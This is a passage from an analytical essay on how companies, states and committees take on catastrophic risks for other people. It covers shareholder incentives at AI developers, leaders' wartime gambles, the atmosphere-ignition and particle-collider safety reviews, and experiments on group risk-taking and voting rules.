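Diversification also works differently when shareholders could die. If the $10 billion company has a project that should gain $3 billion but carries a 0.1% chance of extinction, the investor with $10,000 of shares can expect to gain about $3,000. At the project leader's rate of $1,000 for each 1-in-10,000 chance of death, the risk is equivalent to a $10,000 loss. The investor should want the company to refuse the project, because each shareholder bears the full risk of dying in return for only a share of the profit.

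A founder who owns 2% of the company would gain $60 million from the same project. Even if the founder were rich enough to demand a hundred times as much as the investor to accept the same risk of death, that would be only $1 million. The most dangerous owners of a company that might cause extinction are therefore those with large stakes, who are also the most likely to control it.

Small shareholders still might not vote to stop, since many may think the risk is negligible or expect a rival to build the same system. Founders may care more about curing diseases than about their shares. But a small investor and a founder have opposite financial incentives here, and the claim that shareholders want more risk is true only of risks to their money.

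The theory of limited liability fits much better for an enormous disaster that most people survive, such as a cyberattack that disables hospitals and power grids. If Anthropic caused $500 billion of harm and had only the $131 billion that Mowshowitz says it has on hand, it could pay about a quarter of the damages. Its suppliers would probably claim some of that money too. A company's owners can also lose the value of its future profits, so a highly valued developer has more to lose than its cash, and more reason to be careful than the $10 billion company in the example.

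*When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (Trout, 2025) gives several other reasons why frontier developers may take too little care. Safety research is expensive, and much of its benefit goes to competitors who can copy the results. A serious accident would damage the whole industry's reputation, so the company that caused it would bear only part of that loss. Young companies also tend to have overconfident founders. Trout recommends specialised insurance for developers and works for a company that underwrites AI risks, but these reasons don't depend on insurance being the right remedy.

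Trout expects the problem to be worse when the victims are not customers. If a chatbot gives its users bad medical advice, they can switch to another one, so the developer has a commercial reason to fix the problem. A hospital that suffers an AI-assisted cyberattack may never have bought anything from the model's developer. Precautions to protect that hospital can also lose the developer business. According to EconoTimes' *Anthropic IPO Filing Warns Catastrophic AI Losses Could Exceed Insurance Capacity* (2026), Anthropic told investors that additional safety testing could affect its competitive position.

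## States: leaders, secrecy and accountability to citizens

A state can force people to fund it or work for it. A company can't do this, although it can expose the public to harm. Citizens may have to bear part of a gamble that they voted against or were never told about.

### Taxes, conscription, secrecy and immunity

Taxes spread a loss across many people, as in Arrow and Lind's theorem. If a state loses $10 billion on a failed project, 50 million taxpayers can cover it by paying $200 each, but those who opposed the project have to pay too.

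Conscription concentrates the risk of war on the people drafted instead of spreading it across all citizens. If a government drafts a million young men and 3% of them die, 30,000 people bear the loss in full, while voters too old to serve can support the war without risking their own lives. In 1969 the United States began drawing birthdays at random to decide whom to draft for the Vietnam War. The lottery made the odds fairer among young men, but it didn't spread the danger beyond them.

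A state can also classify information about a risk, which stops citizens from objecting and outside experts from finding mistakes. It can limit when people may sue it, too. The US government began testing nuclear weapons in Nevada in 1951, and the wind carried fallout over towns in Utah. In 1984 a federal judge held the government liable for ten cases of cancer. An appeals court overturned the judgment in 1987, because American law bars most lawsuits over the government's policy choices. Congress did not set up a compensation scheme until 1990.

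Unlike a judgment-proof company, a state could usually raise the money to pay its victims, but it may have no legal duty to pay them.

These powers are more worrying because officials do not always want what citizens want. *War is Governance* describes how conflicts of interest arise each time someone delegates the authority to fight. These conflicts can be between the public and elected politicians, between politicians and commanders, and between senior officers and their subordinates.

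### Leaders with little left to lose

Suppose a president has a 10% chance of winning the next election. A war with a neighbour has a 30% chance of victory, which would guarantee re-election, and a 70% chance of defeat, which would guarantee losing office. Victory would be worth $20 billion to the country and defeat would cost it $40 billion. The war would therefore cost the country $22 billion on average, but it would triple the president's chance of staying in power.

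A president with an 80% chance of re-election would refuse the same war, because it would cut that chance to 30%. In this simple model, the harm defeat would do to the country does not affect either president's decision.

Political scientists call the unpopular president's choice "gambling for resurrection". It resembles the indebted company owner's gamble, with citizens in the position of the lenders. Downs and Rocke stress in *Conflict, Agency, and Gambling for Resurrection* (1994) that heads of state know much more than citizens about foreign interventions. If the president knows that the chance of victory is 30% but persuades voters that it is 70%, voters will expect an average gain of $2 billion and may support the war.

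Leaders who lose power can also face exile, prison or death. *Which Way Out* (Goemans, 2008) used data on 2,130 leaders who held power between 1919 and 2003. About 8% of those who left office under their country's normal rules, for example after an election, suffered one of these fates within a year. Among those who lost power irregularly, mostly through coups and revolts, the figure was 80%, and 18% died.

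Suppose a leader values staying in power at 10, a safe retirement at 0 and punishment at −10. If defeat brings punishment, the war above, with its 30% chance of victory, is worth 0.3 × 10 − 0.7 × 10 = −4. Suppose also that the leader has a 10% chance of keeping power if there is peace. If losing power in peacetime means a safe retirement, peace is worth 0.1 × 10 = 1, and the leader refuses the war. If it means a coup and punishment, peace is worth 0.1 × 10 − 0.9 × 10 = −8, and the leader accepts the war.

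Goemans's results broadly fit this pattern. Leaders who started international conflicts were less likely to lose power, especially through irregular removal. Defeat raised the risk of irregular but not regular removal. The evidence that victory helps a leader was surprisingly weak. Winston Churchill, for example, lost an election within weeks of victory in Europe. These are associations, and leaders choose their wars, so some who started conflicts may already have been more secure.

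Idi Amin's invasion of Tanzania in 1978 is a clearer example of the motive. Uganda's economy was collapsing, and Amin's purge of his inner circle had provoked an army revolt. When surviving rebels fled over the border, he sent troops after them. Goemans cites contemporaries who thought Amin invaded mainly to deal with the threat from his own army. Tanzania's forces drove Amin into exile the following year.

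The same incentives affect when leaders end a war. In *Fighting for Survival*, Goemans (2000) compared democracies, dictatorships and "mixed" regimes, in which several groups compete for power but much of the population has no say. He found that only leaders of mixed regimes were likely to lose power and be punished further whether their defeat was moderate or disastrous.

Suppose each kind of leader is losing a war and can settle now on moderately bad terms. Fighting on brings a 20% chance of victory and an 80% chance of a disaster that ends in punishment. Using the same values as before:

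| Regime | Leader's fate after settling | Value of settling | Value of fighting on | Choice |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Dictatorship | keeps power | 10 | −6 | settle |
| Democracy | retires safely | 0 | −6 | settle |
| Mixed regime | exile, prison or death | −10 | −6 | fight on |

Goemans found that wars last longer and kill more soldiers on both sides when the losing state is a mixed regime. In *War and Punishment*, he argues that the theory explains why German and Russian leaders kept fighting in the First World War after they realised they were losing.

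This doesn't make democratic leaders reliably cautious. In the table, the democratic leader settles because a disastrous defeat would bring punishment. If even a disastrous defeat meant only retirement, fighting on would be worth 2 and settling 0, so the democrat would gamble too. Earlier studies disagree about whether unpopular leaders start conflicts. According to Goemans's survey, one found no link between American presidents' popularity and their use of force, while another found that British governments behaved more aggressively when support for the prime minister's party was low.

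Debs and Goemans (2010), in *Regime Type, the Fate of Leaders, and War*, conclude that leaders make more concessions for peace when the outcome has less effect on their hold on power and when losing office is less dangerous. A country might therefore benefit from offering a failing leader a comfortable retirement, however unfair that seems. But the leader has to believe the offer. In 1998 British police arrested Augusto Pinochet, Chile's former dictator, over human rights abuses, which showed other leaders that exile might not protect them. Daniel Krcmaric found that leaders responsible for atrocities then became less likely to go into exile, and that civil conflicts involving them lasted longer. Accountability, or having to justify decisions to others who can impose a penalty, may deter leaders from committing crimes but make those who have already committed them more dangerous.

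### Officials who get the blame

Unlike a failing president, an official with a secure job can only lose by taking a risk, particularly if voters notice the harm from bad approvals more than the harm from delay.

Drug approval is the standard example. Suppose a new drug would save 1,000 people over the next year, but there is a 10% chance that it has a hidden side effect that would kill 3,000. Approving it now would save 700 lives on average. Another year of trials would reveal whether the drug has the side effect, but 1,000 people whom the drug would have saved would die in the meantime.

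If the public blames the regulator for every death from the side effect but for only 5% of the deaths from delay, the regulator will be blamed for an average of 300 deaths if it approves the drug and 50 if it delays. A regulator that wanted to protect its reputation would therefore delay. It would approve the drug only if people blamed it for more than 30% of the deaths from delay. Deaths from delay may attract little blame because the relatives of someone who dies waiting for a drug may not know that it exists.

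The most famous decision in the history of the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) was its refusal to approve thalidomide, a sedative that caused severe birth defects in about 10,000 babies in other countries. From 1960 Frances Kelsey, an FDA reviewer, repeatedly declined to approve the drug. She was right, and President Kennedy gave her a medal. A reviewer who approved a good drug a year early would probably not receive a similar honour.

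This caution weakens when the people harmed by delay know that it is harming them. In October 1988 AIDS activists protested at the FDA's headquarters to demand faster access to experimental treatments, and over the next few years the agency loosened its rules. The patients knew about the drugs, and many expected to die before the usual trials finished.

Accountability can make a state more or less cautious, depending on what officials expect to happen if they do nothing and on which harms the public can see. Secrecy weakens both the pressure to avoid risks and the pressure to take them, because voters can't punish officials for a blunder that stays classified, and patients can't campaign for a treatment they have never heard of.

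### Could an atomic bomb ignite the atmosphere?

During the Second World War, American scientists working in secret had to consider a risk to everyone on Earth. *Bethe, Teller, Trinity and the End of Earth*, by the journalist John Horgan, includes a 1991 interview in which the physicist Hans Bethe recalled the episode.

In 1942 a group of about eight physicists met in Berkeley, California, to discuss nuclear weapons. One of them, Edward Teller, asked what an atomic bomb would do to the air. Nitrogen makes up most of the atmosphere, and two nitrogen nuclei can fuse and release energy. If the explosion started enough of these reactions, their heat might start more, and they could spread around the world.

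Robert Oppenheimer, who later directed the Los Alamos laboratory, took the question to his superior, Arthur Compton. Meanwhile Bethe calculated how easily the nuclei would react and found the danger "incredibly unlikely". Bethe recalled that his calculation soon convinced Teller, and Oppenheimer after he returned. Teller later asked another physicist, Emil Konopinski, to study the problem in more detail at Los Alamos.

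Konopinski, Teller and a colleague set out the analysis in a report dated 1946, a year after the first nuclear test. For the reaction to spread, each newly heated region of air has to produce more energy than it loses. Hot electrons radiate energy, and air is so transparent to this radiation that most of it escapes. Where the physicists were unsure of a quantity, they chose the more dangerous value, assuming for example that nitrogen nuclei react about as often as their size allows.

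Even so, the losses always exceeded the gains, according to the report as quoted in Inside Science's *The Fear of Setting the Planet on Fire with a Nuclear Weapon*. The margin was smallest at extremely high temperatures, where the losses were about 1.6 times the gains, but only bombs far larger than any then planned could have reached those temperatures. In a fireball that big, the electrons would also lose more energy through collisions with light, known as the Compton effect.

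The report left open a "distant probability" that some more complicated kind of burning could sustain itself, and it called for further work because the argument was complex and lacked satisfactory experimental support. It also warned that a reaction which stopped after a few hundred metres might still spread catastrophic contamination. But Bethe told Horgan that he had been completely certain before the first test, and that his only worry had been whether the bomb's initiator would work.

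The well-known figure of three in a million comes from an article that the novelist Pearl Buck published in 1959 after interviewing Compton. According to Nautilus, Compton decided that the project should go ahead only if the chance of destroying the world was below that figure, and the scientists' estimate supposedly met that condition. Horgan gives the figure as one in three million, a ninth as large.

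In *A critical look at risk assessments for global catastrophes*, the physicist Adrian Kent (2003) doubts that any meaningful calculation could have produced such a number. The 1946 report contains no estimate of the probability and nothing from which to derive one. When Kent contacted Bethe through an intermediary in 2000, Bethe suggested that Compton had made the figure up "off the top of his head". In the 1970s, however, Bethe had written that Buck "completely misunderstood" Compton, which is hard to reconcile with Compton having made the figure up.

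Kent thinks it significant that Compton apparently never corrected the article, though it made him look as if he had risked humanity's future. Compton probably did say something of the kind, but the three-in-a-million figure is evidence only of the risk he thought acceptable, or remembered thinking acceptable fourteen years after the test, not of the actual chance that the bomb would destroy the world.

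That threshold, a three-in-a-million chance of killing everyone, amounts to about 7,000 expected deaths among the roughly 2.3 billion people alive in 1945. The war had killed more than 20,000 people a day on average, so someone who took a person-affecting view might have accepted the risk to shorten the war by even one day. Someone who also valued future generations would have wanted a much lower limit.

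Secrecy limited discussion of the danger to physicists on the project and their superiors. The government did not ask voters, the people living near the test site in New Mexico, or neutral countries. Harry Truman did not learn what the project was for until he became president, three months before the test. According to Bethe, even Compton had not seen Bethe's own calculations or Konopinski's. If that is right, Compton, who supposedly set the threshold, never checked for himself whether the project met it.

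The war was a good reason not to publish the calculations, but the project could have had them checked by physicists who had security clearance and no part in designing the bomb. The bomb designers were right about the atmosphere, but a later group overlooked the contribution of one form of lithium to the reaction in an American hydrogen bomb. It exploded in 1954 with about two and a half times the predicted force, and fallout reached inhabited islands in the Pacific and the crew of a Japanese fishing boat.

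### Safety reviews of particle colliders

Physicists faced a similar question in public in 1999, when the Relativistic Heavy Ion Collider at Brookhaven, a US government laboratory, was nearly ready. Some people feared it might create a "strangelet", a hypothetical lump of matter that could convert the Earth into the same kind of matter. Physicists had strong theoretical reasons to think this impossible. Two groups also looked for evidence in space, where natural collisions should already have destroyed the Moon or many stars if strangelets were dangerous.

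Evidence of this kind gives an upper limit on the risk, which may be zero. A group from CERN, the European particle physics laboratory, calculated that ten years of collider experiments had at most a 1-in-50-million chance of quickly destroying the Earth. Kent multiplies this by six billion people to get an expected toll of up to 120 deaths. He argues that the US government would never have authorised the collider if it were certain to kill 120 people, so the limit alone should not reassure anyone. The CERN group's leader called this multiplication "absurd".

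The group also wrote that the collider could safely run for 500 million years. Running it that long would carry a 63% chance of destroying the planet if the yearly risk equalled the group's own limit. The group advising Brookhaven made a worse mistake in the first version of its paper, when it said that limits as weak as about 1 in 10,000 left "a comfortable margin of error".

After Kent objected, the Brookhaven group withdrew its reassuring descriptions and said it was not trying to decide what risk was acceptable, though it still thought the theoretical arguments were sufficient. Kent understood that the US government had approved the experiments partly on the basis of the first version, and he knew of no attempt by Brookhaven to seek approval again. In April 2003 the laboratory's website still linked to the uncorrected paper.

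Kent compares the bounds on the collider risk with British rules on nuclear waste, under which a risk of killing about five people must stay below one in a million a year. Scaled up to the world's population, the same standard gives a limit of roughly 1 in a quadrillion (10⁻¹⁵) a year. That is one ten-millionth of the yearly chance of a 10-kilometre asteroid hitting the Earth, and Kent acknowledges that such a strict limit might prevent worthwhile research. Unlike an asteroid impact, however, the Brookhaven experiments could have been delayed while physicists tightened the bounds.

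Kent's objection to the procedure is more persuasive than any particular number. Theoretical physicists and administrators chose the safety standard, although they had no special expertise in risk to the public and many had an interest in the experiments. He wanted governments to agree on acceptable limits beforehand and to involve experts with no stake in the result.

CERN's Large Hadron Collider had a stronger safety case. *Review of the Safety of LHC Collisions* (Ellis, Giudice and colleagues, 2008) compared the collider's collisions with those of cosmic rays, particles from space that constantly strike the Earth. More than 3 × 10²² cosmic rays have hit the Earth with at least as much energy as the collider's collisions, equivalent to running its whole experimental programme about 100,000 times.

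The comparison isn't perfect, because any black hole created by a cosmic ray might fly straight through the Earth, while one from the collider could be slow enough to stay. Ellis and colleagues answered that the Earth or the Sun would stop electrically charged black holes, that very dense stars would stop even neutral ones, and that all these bodies still exist. They concluded that there was "no basis for any conceivable threat".

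Anyone who knows the physics can check this argument, which matters because the reviewers were not independent. CERN's management commissioned the review, and four of its five authors worked in CERN's theory division. An earlier panel of independent experts had reached the same conclusion in 2003.

People who remained unconvinced by CERN's safety argument had little chance of testing it in court. Johnson (2009), in *The Black Hole Case*, explains that CERN's member states gave it immunity from legal process in its host countries, Switzerland and France. A US court also dismissed a lawsuit for lack of jurisdiction, so no judge ruled on the safety argument. Johnson proposes that judges in such cases examine how experts reached their conclusion, including possible bias and errors in their work. A judge could identify a conflict of interest without settling a dispute about black holes.

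### How far the comparison with AI goes

Writers often compare AI to the ignition story, as *Film review Oppenheimer (2023), runaway fusion, and runaway AI* (2025) does. The closest similarity is that a small number of experts judge a danger to everyone, and many of them want the project to succeed. If a government classified its AI research, it could also reproduce the secrecy of the wartime project.

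The wartime physicists could compare energy gained with energy lost, and the collider reviewers could point to billions of years of cosmic rays that had left the Earth intact. There is no comparable natural record for superintelligent AI. Developers can test the AI systems they have built, but it is disputed whether those tests will predict how a much more capable system behaves.

It is also unclear what the wartime officials would have done about a serious risk. Compton's reported threshold is more than 30,000 times lower than the bottom of Amodei's range of 10% to 25% for AI. This gap may not mean that standards have fallen, because Amodei was estimating a danger, while Compton was reportedly saying what he would accept. A strict threshold is also easy to announce when the scientists involved already think the risk is practically zero. If Bethe had calculated a 10% chance of igniting the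 atmosphere, the project might have stopped, or the government might have looked for physicists with a lower estimate.

The Brookhaven case is probably more useful for judging published AI safety reports. Publication let an outsider find a serious error, and the authors corrected it, but the experiments went ahead without a new decision. An outside critic of an AI company's report could likewise be right and change nothing unless someone has the power to reopen the decision.

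Goemans's findings concern wars and crises, so applying them to AI is partly guesswork. A leader who expected defeat or a coup might deploy an untested military AI system for the same reason that other leaders have fought on in losing wars. By contrast, a civilian regulator that had to approve each new model might become as cautious as the FDA. Military officials in the same government could be blamed for falling behind a rival state, which would push them towards accepting the risk.

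## How discussion and voting change a group's risk-taking

Leaders may gamble with other people's lives because their interests differ from those people's. But even when all the members of a board or cabinet want the same outcome and would share the loss, the group can take a risk that most of them would refuse on their own. Members usually talk before they decide, and they need a rule for combining their opinions. Both the discussion and the rule can change how much risk the group accepts.

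### From the risky shift to polarisation

The experiments began in 1961 with Stoner's master's thesis at MIT, *A comparison of individual and group decisions involving risk*. Stoner asked management students to advise people facing imaginary dilemmas. In one, an engineer could leave a secure job for a better-paid one at a new company that might fail. Each student gave the lowest chance of the company succeeding at which they would recommend the move. The students then discussed the dilemma in groups and agreed on a single figure.

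A lower figure means bolder advice, and the groups tended to settle on a figure below the average of those their members had given. Psychologists called this the "risky shift". It surprised them because writers on organisations had generally assumed that groups either make people more cautious or average out their opinions, as *Diffusion of Responsibility and Level of Risk Taking in Groups* (Wallach, Kogan and Bem, 1963) points out.

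Groups became more cautious about some other dilemmas, such as whether a quarrelling couple should marry. In 1969, the psychologists Serge Moscovici and Marisa Zavalloni offered an explanation for shifts in both directions. They asked French students to discuss President de Gaulle, whom most liked, and Americans, whom most disliked. Brauer et al. (1995) report that discussion strengthened both attitudes.

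This effect is known as group polarisation. Discussion among people who already lean the same way tends to push them further in that direction, rather than splitting the group into two camps. Talking makes members bolder if most of them already think the engineer should take the new job, and more cautious if most think the couple should wait. So researchers may have found the risky shift first because Stoner's dilemmas mostly described ambitious people with attractive opportunities.

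### Why talking changes minds

One explanation for the shift is that people hear new arguments. Suppose three directors each know two arguments for a project and one against it, and all nine arguments are different. After the meeting, each director has heard six arguments for and three against, so the lead in favour has grown from one to three. If they had all known the same three arguments, they would have learned nothing and, on this theory, their views would not have shifted.

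Another explanation is social comparison. People who admire boldness, for example, may like to think they are bolder than average. When they learn that others are just as bold, they take a bolder position to stay above average, or at least to avoid looking timid.

The two theories make different predictions about a group split into two opposed factions. Social comparison should drive the factions apart, since members want to impress their own side. Exchanging arguments should bring them together, because each side hears many arguments that are new to it. *Depolarization of attitudes in groups* describes two experiments with 455 students in which the factions moved much closer together. The groups also polarised in the usual way, but that effect was small by comparison.

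This result favours the arguments theory, but it doesn't rule out a role for comparison. *Persuasive argumentation and social comparison as determinants of attitude polarization* defends the view that arguments are enough to cause the shift. Critics of that view thought that people's wish to compare well with others causes the shift and that arguments only make it easier. Brauer et al. add a third possible cause, that people's views become more extreme when they repeat them.

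How a board can avoid talking itself into a gamble depends on which of these causes is responsible. If members are swayed by the arguments they hear, it helps to include people who lean the other way and know different facts. If members mainly want to impress one another, it may help more to collect their opinions privately before the meeting.

### Sharing the blame

Wallach and colleagues thought groups took more risks because members felt less responsible for a joint decision. To test this "diffusion of responsibility", they ran an experiment with real money and 336 students at the University of Colorado. The students worked in groups of three same-sex strangers.

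Each student chose how hard a question to attempt from old college entrance tests. A question that 10% of test-takers had failed paid 17 cents for a correct answer, and one that 90% had failed paid $1.50. The researchers set the prizes so that every level paid about 15 cents on average. Harder questions were therefore riskier without paying more on average, so a risk-averse person should avoid them.

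The students first made five choices alone. They then made five more under conditions that varied in who chose the difficulty and who had to answer. When one person answered for everyone, all three won the full prize or all three won nothing. For the men, the average difficulty changed as follows, in percentage points of test-takers who had failed the question:

| Who chose the difficulty | Who answered | Change |
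| --- | --- | --- |
| each student alone | each student | +2.4 |
| the group | each student | +5.6 |
| each student alone | a random member, for everyone | −1.6 |
| the group | a random member, for everyone | +9.4 |
| the group | a member the group picked, for everyone | +12.5 |

Men who had to choose alone on behalf of others became more cautious. But when the group chose together and one member had to answer for everyone, the men took the largest risks of all. Wallach and colleagues suggest that failing the others is easier to bear if they agreed to the attempt.

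This reversal is the best evidence in the experiment for diffusion of responsibility, but several of the comparisons are weak. The difference between 5.6 and 9.4 could easily be due to chance. The difference between 2.4 and 5.6 was statistically significant only on a one-tailed test, which looks only for an effect in the predicted direction. Groups that could pick who answered may also have picked their best member, in which case choosing a harder question was good judgement. The women did not follow the same pattern, and shifted clearly towards risk only when the group picked who would answer.

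Runyan, in *The Group Risky Shift Effect as a Function of Affective Bonds*, found other signs that responsibility affects risk-taking. Groups choosing a gamble for an outsider took more risk when their decision was advisory than when it was binding. Groups of friends also took more risk than groups of strangers. If the difference between advisory and binding decisions holds outside the laboratory, a committee that only advises a chief executive may recommend more risk than it would accept if it had the final say.

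Diffusion of responsibility can't be the full explanation, though, because it predicts only shifts towards risk and doesn't obviously explain why groups sometimes become more cautious than their members.

Wallach and colleagues worried about military advisers who must decide quickly whether an ambiguous warning means a nuclear attack is coming. They acknowledged that such stakes might create pressures their experiment did not capture, which seems right, since no student could earn more than $15.

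### Groups betting real money

Economists returned to the question in the 2000s, using lotteries with known odds. Shupp and Williams (2008), in *Risk preference differentials of small groups and individuals*, asked people how much they would pay for a chance to win $20, with the chance ranging from 10% to 90%. Groups of three talked face to face and had to agree on a bid for a $60 prize. Each member's share was still $20, so risk spreading can't explain any difference between groups and individuals.

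The most a person or group will bid for a lottery is its certainty equivalent. The ratio of this bid to the lottery's average payoff is 1 for a risk-neutral bidder and lower for a risk-averse one. An early version of the study, *Risk Preference Differentials of Small Groups and Individuals*, compared 52 individuals with 16 groups. The groups' ratios varied less than the individuals' in seven of the nine lotteries.

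Groups were clearly more cautious than individuals when the chance of winning was 40% or less. At 50% to 70%, groups and individuals were about equally cautious. At 80% or more, groups were close to risk-neutral and bid slightly more than individuals. Shupp and Williams then had people bid alone before joining a group. Discussion made bids more cautious in the four lotteries with the lowest chances of winning, but had no significant effect in the other five.

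A project that usually succeeds but occasionally ends badly is more like the 90% lottery than the 10% one, so these results give little reason to expect a committee to be especially careful about an unlikely disaster. But the chance of losing was never below one in ten, and nobody could lose more than the money the researchers had given them.

*Comparing Small-Group and Individual Behavior in Lottery-Choice Experiments* (Baker, Laury and Williams, 2007) used a list of ten choices between a safe and a risky lottery, designed by the economists Charles Holt and Susan Laury. In Holt and Laury's original version, the safe lottery paid $2.00 or $1.60, and the risky one paid $3.85 or $0.10. In both lotteries, the chance of the higher payment rose from 10% in the first choice to 100% in the last. Someone who cared only about the average payoff would pick the safe lottery four times and then switch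 to the risky one, while a risk-averse person would switch later.

Baker and colleagues found that separate samples of individuals and groups of three made about the same number of safe choices overall. But groups came closer to maximising their average payoff when the odds were very low or very high. They took fewer poor gambles at odds of 10% to 30% and refused fewer good ones at 80% or more. Some apparent changes in risk tolerance may therefore be groups correcting their members' mistakes.

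When the same people chose alone, then in a group, then alone again, the groups made significantly more safe choices than their members had made alone, on average. Being in a group also affected the choices people later made alone, so they had not simply gone along with the group to avoid conflict.

Voting can make groups more cautious even without discussion. In *Group and individual risk preferences*, Masclet, Colombier and colleagues (2009) recruited salaried and self-employed workers and found that groups voting on lotteries were more likely than individuals to choose safe ones. In an earlier version by Masclet, Loheac and colleagues (2006), anonymous groups of three voted repeatedly until they agreed, and the more cautious members were less likely than the bolder ones to change their votes.

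In that version, people could also choose whether to decide alone or in a group, and those who liked risk were more willing to decide alone. If the same is true in business, people who like risk may be the least likely to accept a cautious board, even though they most need one.

Other experiments had different results. *Comparing group and individual choices under risk and ambiguity* found that groups tended to be less risk-averse than individuals, although the difference was significant only when the odds were known and the group had to be unanimous. Harrison, Lau and colleagues had groups of three vote by majority without talking, and found no difference between their choices and individuals'. Most of these lottery experiments found groups at least as cautious as individuals.

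### Why the same group can look bold or cautious

Some apparent shifts may not involve anyone changing their mind. In *How individual preferences are aggregated in groups*, Ambrus, Greiner and Pathak asked people in groups of five to say privately which lotteries the whole group should take. Each answer had a chance of becoming the group's actual choice, so people had a reason to answer honestly. The five then talked for as long as they liked and decided however they chose.

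The groups' decisions were more cautious than the average of their members' private answers, but very close to the median member's, the one in the middle when members are ranked from cautious to bold. In these experiments, the median member happened to be more cautious than the average.

Suppose each of five directors has a limit on the chance of a serious accident they would accept in a project. If they vote honestly, a majority will approve the project only if its risk is within the median director's limit. If approval has to be unanimous, the risk must be within the most cautious director's limit.

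| Directors' limits | Average | Limit under majority rule | Limit under unanimity |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.1%, 1%, 2%, 5%, 20% | 5.6% | 2% | 0.1% |
| 1%, 14%, 15%, 16%, 17% | 12.6% | 15% | 1% |

If both boards decide by majority rule, a researcher who compares each decision with the members' average opinion will report a shift towards caution in the first board and towards risk in the second, even though no director has changed their mind. Ambrus and colleagues suggest that differences of this kind could explain why earlier experiments found shifts in opposite directions.

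Discussion still matters under this explanation. Ambrus and colleagues found that people later moved their own choices towards what their group had decided, especially if they had started with extreme opinions. Discussion therefore brought opinions closer together in these groups, whereas it made the French students' shared opinions more extreme. This may be because the French students already leaned the same way, while the lottery groups contained both cautious and bold people.

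Besides the median member, the most cautious and second-boldest members also affected the lottery groups' decisions, but their effects roughly cancelled out. One theory of bargaining that Ambrus and colleagues discuss predicts that patient groups end up near the median and impatient ones nearer the average. A board in a hurry may therefore give more weight to its extreme members than one with plenty of time.

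### Majority, unanimity and what happens by default

*Group decision rules and group rationality under risk* separates the effect of communication from "aggregation", the direct effect of a decision procedure when nobody talks or changes their mind. Aggregation alone can exaggerate a common opinion. If 70% of people in a profession would approve a project, a board of five drawn at random from that profession has an 84% chance of approving it by majority vote. If only 30% would approve, the board's chance is 16%. An outsider could easily mistake this for polarisation.

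If their decisions had to be unanimous, the same boards would approve the project 17% and 0.2% of the time. Adding members makes unanimous approval less likely, because each new member could veto the project. If each member had a 90% chance of approving, independently of the others, a board of five would agree unanimously to approve 59% of the time and a board of twelve 28% of the time.

Unanimity produces caution only if failure to agree means that the group refuses the gamble. If a project is already running and the board needs a unanimous vote to stop it, the boldest director can keep it going. With the first set of limits in the table, a board that needed unanimity to start a project would tolerate an accident risk of at most 0.1%. The same board would let a running project continue at anything up to 20%. (If any one director can start the project alone, the boldest decides that too.)

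In the lottery experiments, groups could not refuse to gamble. Each had to pick one of two lotteries or name a price, so a cautious member had no safe outcome to hold out for and had to persuade the others or outlast them. A director who can block a project is in a much stronger position, so the experiments probably understate how cautious a real board would be if it required unanimity.

Voting also gives every member the same weight, whatever they stand to lose. Gollier (2003), in *Collective Risk-Taking Decisions with Heterogeneous Beliefs*, considers a group whose members disagree about the odds but share their risks efficiently. A member whom the others fully insure against a loss bears none of the risk, so that member's beliefs should have no influence on the decision. On a real board, a director who would lose nothing from a failed project can cast the deciding vote.

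### Choosing for other people

Committees often take risks on behalf of people who aren't in the room. We might expect them to be more careful with other people's money or health than with their own, and the men in Wallach and colleagues' experiment were more careful with risks to others as long as they chose alone.

Batteux, Ferguson and Tunney (2019), in *Do our risk preferences change when we make decisions for others?*, combined 78 results from 49 studies with 7,576 participants and found no overall difference in risk-taking between choosing for oneself and choosing for someone else. But when choosing for others, people were more cautious about medical risks and less cautious about social ones, such as asking someone out.

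Whether a choice was framed as a possible gain or a possible loss also made a difference. There is therefore no general reason to expect decision-makers to take more risk, or less, with other people's welfare than with their own. Evidence about how a health ministry treats patients' risks has to come from medical decisions, because results about money or friendship may show the opposite.

### When every condition passes but most directors object

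Voting can also produce a decision that conflicts with what most members believe. Suppose three directors agree that their company should release a product only if its safeguards work and its benefits are large. They vote separately on the two conditions.

| Director | Do the safeguards work? | Are the benefits large? | Should the company release it? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| First | yes | yes | yes |
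| Second | yes | no | no |
| Third | no | yes | no |
| Majority | yes | yes | no |

Both conditions pass two to one, so a board that votes on the conditions releases the product. If the directors vote directly on the release, they reject it two to one. Philosophers call this the discursive dilemma. Christian List and Philip Pettit proved in 2002 that the problem extends beyond majority voting. No procedure can guarantee consistent group judgements on connected questions if it accepts any consistent set of individual opinions, treats all members equally and applies the same rule to every question.

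When a release needs every condition to hold, a board that votes on each condition separately is never more cautious than one that votes directly on the release. If a majority favours release, the directors in that majority accept every condition, so each condition must pass. But as the table shows, every condition can also pass without a majority favouring release.

If the board also votes on a third condition, for example that the release is legal, and each director doubts a different condition, all three conditions pass two to one even though no director thinks the company should release the product. The board then takes a gamble that every director would refuse, without any risk spreading, change of mind or conflict of interest.

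Voting on the conditions can still be right. Suppose each director independently has an 80% chance of judging each condition correctly. If both conditions are true, voting on them leads to a release 80% of the time, compared with 70% for a direct vote. But if the benefits are large and the safeguards don't work, voting on the conditions leads to a wrong release 9% of the time, compared with 7% for a direct vote. A direct vote therefore makes more sense when a bad release would do much more harm than a missed opportunity.

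Organisations can run into this problem without holding formal votes on each condition. A company might ask its engineers whether the safeguards work and its economists whether the benefits are large, then go ahead with a release if both groups say yes. Nobody has to consider both questions together, so the company may not notice that most of the people it consulted would object to the release.

### When everyone agrees for incompatible reasons

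A unanimous vote can be misleading if members agree only because they disagree about the facts. Gilboa, Samuelson and Schmeidler (2013), in *No-Betting-Pareto Dominance*, credit the philosopher and economist Philippe Mongin with calling this "spurious unanimity". In their example, Ann and Bill each bet a dollar on whether oil will be above $100 a barrel in a year. Ann thinks the chance is two thirds, while Bill thinks it is one third. Both expect to gain a third of a dollar on average, but they can't both be right.

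A board can do something similar. Suppose two directors are deciding whether to release an AI model. The first wants a product that sells, and thinks there is a 90% chance that the model is highly capable. The second worries about misuse, and thinks there is a 90% chance that the model is too weak to be dangerous. On each director's own scale, releasing the model is worth 10 if it is as they expect and −20 if it isn't, while not releasing it is worth 0.

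Each director values the release at 0.9 × 10 − 0.1 × 20 = 7, so both vote in favour. But the first would support it only if the chance of a highly capable model were above two thirds, and the second only if it were below one third. If they compared their evidence and agreed on a probability, at least one would object, whatever the probability was. At 50%, for example, both would value the release at −5 and vote against it.

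Gilboa and colleagues therefore propose an extra test for unanimous decisions under uncertainty. There must be at least one set of beliefs that, if everyone held it, would lead everyone affected by the choice to prefer the option. The release fails this test, and so does Ann and Bill's bet.

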